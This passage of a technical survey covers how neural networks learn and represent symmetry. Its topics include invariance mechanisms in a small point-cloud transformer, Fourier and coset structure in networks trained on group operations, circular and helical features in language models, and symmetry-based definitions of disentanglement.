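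The architecture did not enforce rotational symmetry, so the result supports the hypothesis that good geometric features help independently of that constraint, at least for high-order outputs.

### Which symmetries a small transformer learns

PET's inputs already exclude absolute position, so it does not have to learn symmetry under shifts. Santos-Escriche and colleagues instead trained their transformer on the raw coordinates of transformed sets of points. It had two layers, each with one attention head, and about 51,000 parameters.

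On ModelNet10, a collection of furniture and other household objects, networks learned shifts and rescalings most easily. They needed more transformed copies of each object to learn rotations, but also reached high accuracy on them. Combinations of these transformations were harder to learn, and shears and other linear maps that distort angles were harder still.

A strong shear can make a chair hard to recognise, so low accuracy under shears might be due to the task rather than the network. Santos-Escriche and colleagues therefore built a second dataset whose classes stay the same under any stretching or shearing: a sphere, a ring, a double ring, two separate spheres and two linked rings. The transformer still needed many more copies for the groups that distort angles, and its accuracy on them remained lower.

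Group size may explain part of the gap, since larger groups are harder to cover with a fixed number of examples, but it can't explain all of it. On the second dataset, the transformer efficiently learned the seven-dimensional group of rotations, shifts and rescalings, but not the eight-dimensional group of linear maps that preserve volume and handedness.

A classifier that is exactly invariant to rotations and to shifts is automatically invariant to both together. Santos-Escriche and colleagues offer three reasons why learning them together is still harder. Randomly transformed copies of the training data cover the larger group of transformations more thinly, small errors in each invariance can add up, and the same parts of the network have to serve several purposes. They found no sign that different attention heads specialise in different symmetries, and adding heads improved the results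 only slightly.

### Inner products, relative coordinates and normalisation

Santos-Escriche and colleagues examined the transformer's attention layers to see how it becomes invariant. For each point i, attention computes a score for every point j, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the points' features. Apart from a constant factor, the score is x_iᵀBx_j, where B is a learned matrix.

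**Rotation.** If B is the identity matrix, the score is the inner product of the two points. A quarter-turn moves the points (3, 4) and (1, 2) to (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and their inner product stays 11. If B doubles the first coordinate, the same turn changes the score from 14 to 19. The attention weights depend only on the differences between the scores for the same point i, so they can stay the same under rotation even if B isn't exactly the identity or a multiple of it. In transformers trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights for new objects hardly changed when the objects turned.

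Stable attention weights don't by themselves make a classifier invariant, because the features that attention adds up can still turn with the object. This is an advantage in tasks where the output should turn with the object too. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the directions perpendicular to an object's surface, and found that the attention weights stayed nearly constant while the features turned approximately with the object. However, the matrix that produces these features didn't satisfy the constraint for equivariant layers, so the symmetry was approximate and held only for objects like those in the data.

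**Translation.** A network can remove a shift by measuring all positions from one of the points, called the landmark. If the landmark is at (1, 1), the point (4, 5) has the relative position (3, 4). Shifting both by (10, 0) moves them to (11, 1) and (14, 5), and the relative position is still (3, 4).

The first layer of the trained transformer did something similar. Its attention concentrated on a single point, often the same one in every shifted copy of an object. The attention output pointed in roughly the opposite direction to the features it was added to, so adding it acted as a subtraction. Because attention concentrated on one point, the layer was not subtracting the centre of all the points or comparing each point with its near neighbours, the two other methods the researchers considered.

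The subtraction requires a *residual connection*, a path that adds a layer's input directly to its output. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues removed these connections, the network could no longer be both accurate and invariant to shifts.

**Scale.** Transformers normalise a point's features by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This turns both (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) into about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), so the scale disappears. A network stripped down to normalisation and attention easily became invariant to rescaling.

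In the full transformer, the residual connections carry unnormalised features past this step. The trained network compensated for this in its second layer, where the attention output was much larger than the features it was added to. Residual connections therefore help with symmetry under shifts but hinder symmetry under rescaling.

The experiments with stripped-down networks show that these mechanisms can work. The evidence that full transformers rely on them is weaker, since it consists of patterns in their activations. Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not test whether interfering with a mechanism in a trained network breaks the symmetry, and they leave this to future work.

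### Beyond the range of training

A network that has learned a general mechanism should also handle larger transformations than it saw in training. Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested this with the following ranges, on objects whose coordinates initially lay between −1 and 1:

| Transformation | Training | Test of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
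| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Rescaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The transformer extrapolated well to larger sizes, as did Deep Sets and PointNet, a network with modules for aligning a set of points. For rotations, the transformer was only slightly less accurate than PointNet, although it had no alignment module. Shifts were the hardest case. Deep Sets did little better than guessing, while the transformer was a little more accurate than PointNet and much closer to invariant. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the transformer's predictions also held up well beyond the training range, though shifts were again the weakest case.

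Shifts may cause trouble because they alter the attention scores. Without normalisation, shifting an object by t adds tᵀB(x_j − x_k) to the score difference between points j and k. This term grows with the shift, so a large enough shift could make the network select a different landmark. If so, shift symmetry extrapolates worst even though it is one of the easiest symmetries to build in.

The three tests aren't equally demanding, because a shift can be arbitrarily large but no rotation exceeds 180°. Some objects also look much the same after a half-turn. For example, a rectangular table turned by 170° about its vertical axis looks like one turned by 10° the other way, which is within the training range. None of the tests went further than about twice the training range, so they don't establish that the network would work on an object shifted by 100.

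### Image networks from layer to layer

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes two scores for image networks, neither of which requires prior knowledge of how the internal features should transform. The method runs a layer on a batch of images and on transformed copies of them, then reduces each set of activations to its main spatial patterns. Next, it finds the combinations of patterns in one set that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other. The *equivariance score* is the average correlation, which is high if a linear map can recover the original patterns from the transformed ones. The *invariance score* is high only if the matching combinations also use the same patterns in the same proportions.

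When Lin and colleagues left the activations of a simple network unchanged, the equivariance and invariance scores were both close to 1. When they shifted, rotated or rescaled the activations, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply. Both scores were close to 0 for unrelated random activations.

They then trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to classify small photographs, and measured its response to slight rotations, shifts and changes of size. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 epochs. This fits the usual view that a classifier represents the position of objects in its early layers and their identity in later ones. In networks that outline objects, which need position information all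 the way to the output, the equivariance score tended to recover in the later layers.

A ResNet-18 trained with augmentation, meaning transformed copies of its training data, had higher equivariance and invariance scores than one trained without it. The equivariance scores in the deeper layers were about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without, and the invariance scores in the deepest layer were about 0.41 and 0.28. A network can therefore gain one property without giving up the other.

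The high scores in early layers may not come from learning. Convolution builds in shifts, and slightly rotating a photograph is almost a linear rearrangement of its pixels, so a layer that changed nothing would also score well. "Equivariance" here is also a weaker condition than usual, since the linear map can be different for each transformation and the maps don't have to form a group representation. The invariance score, as defined in the paper, compares combinations whose coordinates refer to two separately fitted sets of patterns, so some low values may come from the fitting.

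These scores change differently across the layers of other architectures. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the equivariance score rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers and fell back to 0.47, while the invariance score never exceeded about 0.06. For ResNet-101, a deeper convolutional network, the equivariance score fell from 0.94 to 0.51, and the invariance score ended at 0.14.

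These figures leave open which architecture learns symmetry better. According to Santos-Escriche and colleagues, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that transformers trained with augmentation can become more equivariant than convolutional networks. The two studies used different measures, and a network's output can be nearly invariant even if its internal features are not.

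All of these methods are limited because the experimenter has to choose the transformations. A and B need a known group, and a uniform average over it exists only if the group is compact. For shifts and rescalings of unlimited size, the experimenter has to pick a range, and the result depends on that choice. The subspace scores need no group representation, but the experimenter still has to produce the transformed pictures. A network may therefore have learned symmetries that nobody has thought to test. It is also uncertain whether the mechanisms found in a 51,000-parameter transformer trained on sets of points occur in much larger models or with other kinds of data.

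## Circles and other group structure found inside trained networks

Some tasks, such as adding hours on a clock, consist entirely of a group operation, whereas recognising furniture at any angle involves more than rotation. Very small networks can solve these pure group tasks, and mathematicians know the irreps of the groups involved, so researchers can compare what they find inside the networks with the theory.

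### Adding on a clock

Seven hours after 8 o'clock, it is 3 o'clock. The hours form a cyclic group under this addition, called addition *modulo* 12. Each hour corresponds to a turn of 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. They add up to 450°, which is 90° after removing a full turn, or 3 o'clock.

A network can do the same calculation with sines and cosines. The angle for 8 has cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87 (short for −√3/2), and the angle for 7 has cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The addition formulas of trigonometry give

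cos(240° + 210°) = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0,

sin(240° + 210°) = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1.

These are the cosine and sine of 90°. To pick an answer, the network can give each hour c the score cos(450° − 30°c). The score is 1 for c = 3, 0.87 for the neighbouring hours 2 and 4, and −1 for 9. The sines and cosines are the entries of 2 × 2 rotation matrices, and the addition formulas give the entries of the product of two such matrices. The calculation therefore uses the rule ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a + b) for a two-dimensional irrep.

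Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add modulo 113. The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered almost all the others correctly. Its calculation has three steps:

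1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, maps a to cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b. Here w_k = 2πk/113, and the network uses five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention layer and the layer of neurons after it combine these values into cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)).
3. The output layer gives each candidate c a score that is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies.

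With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the runners-up 0.998, leaving almost no margin. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 is a runner-up, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

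Some evidence for this account comes from inspecting the network. The matrix that connects its neurons to its outputs consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and a formula of the predicted form explains 95% of the variance in the outputs. Stronger evidence comes from *ablation*, which means removing a component and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs significantly raised the loss (the error that training minimises), while removing every frequency except those five lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also found that the loss halved when they kept only the ten directions of neuron activity, and rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than guessing, when they removed only those ten.

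The algorithm also helps explain why the network generalised abruptly, after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance throughout training when they kept only the five frequencies. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised its training examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually learned the trigonometric method, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Then weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not generalise.

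*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model, trained on pictures that represent numbers, also adds with periodic features and trigonometric identities. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks without attention added by algorithms that don't use these identities.

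### Irreps or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use the same method for any finite group. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some irrep, multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For rotation matrices the score is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so modular addition is a special case.

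Their main example was S₅, the group of all 120 reorderings of five items, in which the order of composition matters. A network with one layer of 128 neurons learned to compose these reorderings using two irreps. The *sign* irrep assigns 1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The *standard* irrep has 4 × 4 matrices, obtained from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices by removing the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which no reordering changes. The network's embeddings filled only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices.

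Ablations again supported the account. Removing the directions for the standard matrix of the product ab raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, even though those directions explained only about 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons. Most of the remaining variance depended on a or b alone, and removing it made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on seven groups, but the choice and number of irreps varied with a network's random starting weights.

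In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. Instead, the neurons seemed to track *cosets*. A coset is the set formed by composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed transformation. For example, the 24 reorderings that put item 5 in place 1 form a coset in S₅.

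One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether the product of two reorderings puts item 5 in place 1. The right-hand reordering acts first and moves item 5 to some place m. The left-hand one then moves whatever is in some place m′ to place 1. Item 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when m = m′. The neuron adds a number that depends on m′ to a number that depends on m:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
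|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the left-hand reordering, by m′ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution of the right-hand reordering, by m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two contributions cancel when the places match. If m′ = 2 and m = 4, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires, which raises the scores of all answers that do not put item 5 in place 1. If m′ = 4 and m = 2, the sum is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so this case needs a second neuron with the opposite signs. Together, neurons for all 25 combinations of item and place identify the correct answer.

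In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on the reorderings of six items, over 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most of them were almost exactly constant on each coset. Stander and colleagues then changed the S₅ networks in ways for which their account makes definite predictions:

| Change to the trained networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% |
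| Reverse the sign of the left contributions only | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both contributions | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

Switching the activation function to the absolute value also lowered the loss, as the coset account predicts. The absolute value is zero only when the contributions cancel, so a single neuron can detect every mismatch. Stander and colleagues argue that there would be no reason to expect the lower loss if the network were multiplying irreducible representations.

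The networks' outputs cannot settle the dispute, because a network that multiplied standard matrices and one that counted shared cosets could give exactly the same scores. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of items it leaves in place, and removing the constant direction subtracts one. So in the standard irrep, the score of c is the number of places where ab and c agree, minus one. This is 4 for the correct answer and 2 for an answer that differs from it by a swap.

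### A common account, and a stricter test

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports structure that both earlier teams had missed. Its central idea is the *ρ-set*, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep only rearrange.

For example, the symmetries of an equilateral triangle have a two-dimensional irrep that acts on the plane, and the three arrows from the centre to the corners form a ρ-set. After any of the six symmetries, the horizontal coordinate of the top corner is 0, −0.87 or 0.87. Two symmetries give each value because they move the corner to the same place, so the coordinate is constant on cosets. It is also a combination of entries of the irrep's matrices. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has this form. For a single neuron's weights, Chughtai's and Stander's observations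 are therefore two aspects of the same structure.

The standard irrep of S₅ has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For each pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, the network has a neuron that contributes

−bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

to the score of the answer z for the inputs x and y. The vector a is the same for all pairs. If x changes to gx and z to gz, each b turns into another member of the set. The terms of the sum change places, but their total stays the same. The same argument works for changes to y on the right. The network is therefore approximately equivariant in each of its two inputs, although nothing in its architecture requires this.

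The sum needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, which explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard irrep much more often than another irrep with 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set of the standard irrep has five vectors, so it needs 25 neurons, while the smallest ρ-set of the other irrep has ten vectors and needs 100.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of such explanations, based on whether they help prove that a network is accurate. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation perfectly. This network is exactly equivariant in both inputs, so checking one pair checks them all. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised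 ones. Wherever the idealised network's lead for the correct answer is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right.

They applied the test to 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not given |

The average for ρ-sets combines networks with very different results. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and almost no accuracy for most of the others. Many failures had visible causes, such as missing neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though all of them had the properties that the two earlier papers described.

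The coset account could still be correct despite the 0% guarantee, since the proof may have given too low a guarantee. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets as described, and got broadly similar results. Interventions like these can rule out an explanation, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is correct.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the same abstract algorithm covers both modular addition and reorderings. The group of numbers modulo 113 has no useful cosets, because 113 is prime and the group's only subgroups are the trivial one and itself. The paper argues that networks instead use *approximate cosets*, sets of answers that make a neuron fire strongly and play the role of cosets.

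### Why invariance leads to waves

Fourier modes also appear in networks not trained to do arithmetic. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that, under certain conditions, an invariant network's weights must take the form of Fourier modes.

The simplest case is a unit that takes a list x of four values and outputs |W · x|, the size of a weighted sum with complex weights W. Suppose cyclically shifting the list never changes the output. Shifting the list has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so W and its shifted version must give the same output for every list. The shifted weights must therefore equal W multiplied by a complex number u of size 1. Four shifts restore the original weights, so u⁴ = 1, and u is 1, i, −1 or −i. The weights are then (w, uw, u²w, u³w), which is a multiple of a Fourier mode.

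The general theorem covers any finite group, including non-commutative ones. It assumes that transforming the input is equivalent to transforming the weights the other way. It also assumes that two settings of the weights with the same sizes can produce the same function only if a unitary matrix (the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection) relates them in each unit. Finally, each unit's weights must be rich enough to produce every matrix of the unit's size. If the network is invariant, the weights of unit i then have the form

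W_i(g) = W_i′ρ_i(g)†,

where ρ_i is an irrep, W_i′ is a fixed matrix and † denotes the conjugate transpose. If the weights are also orthogonal with equal lengths, together they form the Fourier transform of the group, up to a fixed matrix in each unit.

A group's Fourier transform contains the group's whole structure, so it can reveal an unknown symmetry. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of signals that differed by an unknown transformation, then used the weights to work out which transformation results from composing any two. The results were correct for the three groups they report, including the six symmetries of a triangle, and usually remained correct under moderate noise.

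The conditions exclude many practical networks. With real weights, u can only be 1 or −1, so one unit of the kind above can have only two of the four modes. Marchetti and colleagues leave real weights and attention as open problems, and their result for deep networks concerns only the first layer. Their results also don't explain the filters of image networks, which resemble waves confined to a small patch.

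The theorem describes what an invariant network must look like but doesn't show whether training will produce one. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn to compose a sequence of group elements one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how the elements are encoded. The number of neurons such a network needs to learn the task perfectly grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A deeper network can avoid this growth by composing neighbouring pairs in parallel, so eight elements take three rounds.

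### Directions and curves in language models

Language models learn from text, which as a whole has no known symmetry group. Many researchers start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents features as directions and that its activations are sparse sums of these directions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites the example of a "truth direction", along which a simple linear test distinguishes true statements from false ones on many subjects.

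*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more exact definition for yes-or-no attributes. Moving an activation along the attribute's direction should leave the probabilities of unrelated attributes unchanged. The definition needs care because a model's outputs alone don't determine the angles between directions. The outputs depend only on the inner products between two sets of vectors, one for contexts and one for possible next words, so they stay the same if an invertible matrix changes one set and a compensating matrix changes the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which internal representations they treat as equivalent. An invertible matrix can also turn a circle into an ellipse, so the order of the points around a circle is more informative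 than its roundness.

A single direction suits an attribute that varies by degree, but not a cycle such as the days of the week, because a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circles for weekdays and months in the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models had to answer questions such as which month comes four months after January. At many layers, the starting days or months formed a circle in the two directions along which the activations varied most.

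Researchers can test whether a model uses such a circle by changing only the part of an activation that lies in the circle's plane. For example, if a model is asked which day comes two days after Monday, they can replace Monday's position on the circle with Thursday's. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* presents the results of its interventions on the two models as evidence that they compute with the circles.

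According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), language models represent numbers on a *helix*, which combines coordinates that repeat, as last digits do, with one that keeps growing. On a helix that repeats every ten numbers, 3, 13 and 23 lie directly above one another. To add a and b, the models appear to use a version of the clock algorithm. In the model the paper examines layer by layer, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer.

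The paper located these layers by *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the answer changes. It also reports that the helix for a + b has a strong causal effect on the answer. At some layers, this nine-parameter helix fitted the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. The paper found the same helix in all three models it tested.

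A third example comes from predicting line breaks in fixed-width text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line, and found that the count follows a curve in activation space. A curve has the advantage that a measurement along a single direction can peak at a chosen count, whereas on a straight line it only rises or only falls as the count grows.

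Later interventions on this kind of curve gave mixed results. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) removed the directions of a helix fitted to a model's character count. This had little effect on line breaks within the usual range of widths, but errors grew as lines became wider. The paper also trained one copy of the model on the task itself and another to place its counts on an ideal helix. The second copy fitted the helix much better (R² = 0.93 versus 0.73, where 1 is a perfect fit), but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for the first.

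Curved features also affect *steering*, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by moving its activations, usually in a straight line. On a clock face, the straight line from 12 to 6 passes through the centre, where every hour gets the same score, while a path around the rim passes through the hours in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the two paths as a causal test of whether a model's outputs follow the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's predictions depended on the mean of a distribution of numbers. Steering along the curve kept the predictions close to the intended distribution, while steering in a straight line tended to push them away.

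### Circles from the statistics of text

A model can learn to represent the months as a circle without doing calendar arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such circles from how often words occur near each other. The theory covers word embedding models, which assign each word a vector so that the inner products of the vectors reflect these frequencies.

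The four seasons give a small example with invented numbers. Suppose each season has a co-occurrence score of 3 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Subtracting the average score, 2, leaves 1 for the same season, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. These are the inner products of four arrows of length 1 that point up, right, down and left, so the embedding places the seasons on a circle. This happens because the scores depend only on the distance between seasons. The table is therefore a circulant matrix, like a layer equivariant to cyclic shifts, and Fourier modes diagonalise it.

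The circle of months persisted in embeddings of intermediate dimension even when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together. A likely reason is that words such as "snow" and "harvest" still link each month to its neighbours.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other groups. If the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words are invariant under a group, the words' embeddings consist of matrix entries of the group's irreps. This gives the familiar circle for the months of the year, and spherical harmonics for stars and other objects in the sky. The spherical harmonics reproduce a spherical arrangement that other researchers had found in large language models.

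### When a circle is an artefact

Some circles reflect the method of analysis more than the network. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so the vectors for seven weekdays are almost always linearly independent, and a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane. An analyst who looks for a map that arranges the days in a circle will therefore find one, even if the seven vectors are random. A circle is more informative when it appears in the directions of greatest variation, as it did for weekdays and months, because the analyst did not choose those directions to produce it.

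*Principal component analysis*, the standard method for finding these directions, can produce waves from data that contain no oscillation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these *phantom oscillations*, which can arise when the data merely vary smoothly over time or space. If similarity depends mainly on distance, the main directions of variation look like waves, regardless of how the network uses them. In phantom oscillations, lower frequencies typically explain more of the variance. The paper argues that its own network, which predicts properties of atomic nuclei, has structure that smoothness or noise would not produce, such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons.

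Even a genuine circular order may not be continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined 32,799 passages of ordinary text that end in the name of a weekday. Some activations fell between two days, as if the model could represent a time between Monday and Tuesday. To test this, the researchers replaced the last word of each passage with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each, which removes any shift that the preceding text causes in all seven. The paper concludes that the days form seven separate spokes and not a continuous ring. Steering halfway between two days may therefore produce an activation that doesn't correspond to anything in the model's normal operation.

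### A circular code and an equivariant computation

A circle of months is a *code*, a way of arranging inputs, in which moving one month ahead is a 30° rotation. For the *computation* to be equivariant, the answer must also shift with the input. If January plus four months gives May, then February plus four months must give June, and the same must hold for every other starting month and interval.

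A model can have circular representations without using them for arithmetic. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, has circles for weekdays and months but almost completely fails at the arithmetic tasks. The statistical theory explains how this can happen, because co-occurrence alone is enough to produce the circles.

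Correct answers don't imply a circular code either. A lookup table of all 144 sums of a month and an interval gives perfectly equivariant answers but contains no circle. The evidence that a network computes with its circle is strongest for modular addition and the S₅ networks, where researchers traced the calculation from input to output and, for some of the S₅ networks, proved that it gives the right answers. For language models, the evidence comes from interventions on particular layers and tasks. A curve can also fit only over a limited range. An ideal helix fitted the original model's activations fairly well for character counts from 20 to 150 (R² = 0.69), but poorly for counts from 20 to 300 (R² = 0.18).

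## Disentanglement defined by symmetry

A circle of months encodes a single varying factor, but a picture has several, such as an object's position, colour and size. Each number in a network's internal representation may depend on all of them. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if separate parts of it encode separate factors. They hoped that disentangled representations would be easier to interpret and would let networks learn new tasks from fewer examples, because a network learning a task that depends only on colour could ignore the other parts.

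The field had no agreed definition of disentanglement. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) note that researchers disagreed about what counts as a factor, whether a factor may occupy several dimensions, and whether factors have to line up with individual coordinates. They proposed to settle these questions by basing the definition on transformations of the world instead of properties of objects.

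### Separate transformations, separate subspaces

Suppose the group G of transformations is a *direct product* G₁ × … × Gₙ. Each transformation then combines one member of every factor, and members of different factors commute. Let f be the map from states of the world to a network's internal representation. According to Higgins and colleagues, f is disentangled with respect to this product if it meets three conditions:

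1. The group acts on the vectors of the internal representation as well as on the world.
2. The map is equivariant, so f(gw) = g · f(w) for every state w and transformation g.
3. The vector space splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ such that each Gᵢ changes only the part of the vector in Zᵢ.

A disentangled internal representation is *linearly* disentangled if the group acts on it by matrices. In suitable coordinates these matrices are block-diagonal, with one block for each factor. Each block acts on its own subspace, which may have any number of dimensions and whose axes need not coincide with individual neurons.

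### An object on a cyclic grid

In Higgins and colleagues' main example, an object moves on a grid whose opposite edges are joined, and its colour moves around a cycle of hues. Take four columns, four rows and four hues, each numbered from 0 to 3. A linearly disentangled code places each of them on its own circle:

f(x, y, c) = (cos 90°x, sin 90°x, cos 90°y, sin 90°y, cos 90°c, sin 90°c).

Let I be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and Q the quarter-turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The table shows the three diagonal blocks of each matrix, and its effect on an object in column 0 and row 1 with hue 2:

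| Transformation | Blocks | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| None | I, I, I | (1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0) |
| One column to the right | Q, I, I | (0, 1, 0, 1, −1, 0) |
| One row up | I, Q, I | (1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0) |
| Next hue | I, I, Q | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1) |

If we replace the last pair with the cosine and sine of 90°(c − x), no information is lost, because adding x to c − x gives back c. The new code is still equivariant and linear, but a step to the right now has the blocks Q, I and Q⁻¹, so it changes the last pair as well as the first.

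Choosing different axes doesn't make the new code disentangled. In a disentangled code, moving an object from column 0 to column 1 changes only the part of the vector for horizontal position, so the vector must change by the same amount whatever the object's hue. In the new code, the move changes the last pair by (−1, −1) for hue 0 and by (1, −1) for hue 1.

However, the same group can be written as a different product. One factor consists of steps to the right that also advance the hue, another of changes in hue alone, and the third of vertical steps, as before. The first factor changes x but not c − x, and the second changes only c − x, so the new code is disentangled with respect to this product. Higgins and colleagues regard the split into position and colour as the natural one, but their definition takes the split as given. They suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on the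 world, and leave the method to future work.

They also mistakenly suggest that a cycle of four could split further. In a product of two cycles of length two, doing any transformation twice restores the original state, but a single step around a cycle of four must be done four times to do so. A cycle of six does split, into cycles of two and three.

The plain coordinates (x, y, c) are disentangled too, but not linearly, because a step to the right adds 1 to x in every column except the last, where it subtracts 3. Higgins and colleagues trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them, on images of such a grid. The network learned approximately these coordinates, but not the grid's cyclic structure.

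A linear code needs two dimensions for each cycle of more than two steps, because on a single axis a step could only leave a number alone or reverse its sign. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, conclude that an object moving on a cyclic grid needs four dimensions instead of the two that describe its position. (Their proof overlooks the reversal of sign, so it does not rule out a two-dimensional code that records only whether each coordinate is odd or even.)

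### Rotations, walls and things that get eaten

An object's orientation in space is one factor with a subspace of several dimensions, even though the object can turn about three axes. Transformations from different factors commute, and rotations about different axes don't. For example, a quarter-turn about the x-axis followed by one about the y-axis takes an arrow from (0, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 0), while the opposite order takes it to (1, 0, 0). Orientation can still be separate from colour, since turning an object and repainting it commute.

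Other changes have no inverse. Suppose an agent can eat a piece of fruit, and the code is (1, 0) when the fruit is there and (0, 1) when it is gone. The matrix for eating has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends both codes to (0, 1), so it has no inverse and can't be part of a group representation, which consists of invertible matrices. Whether the changes form a group depends on which actions are possible. A switch that makes the fruit appear and disappear would form a group of two elements. Walls cause a similar problem, because an agent that steps right into a wall and then steps left does not return to where it was.

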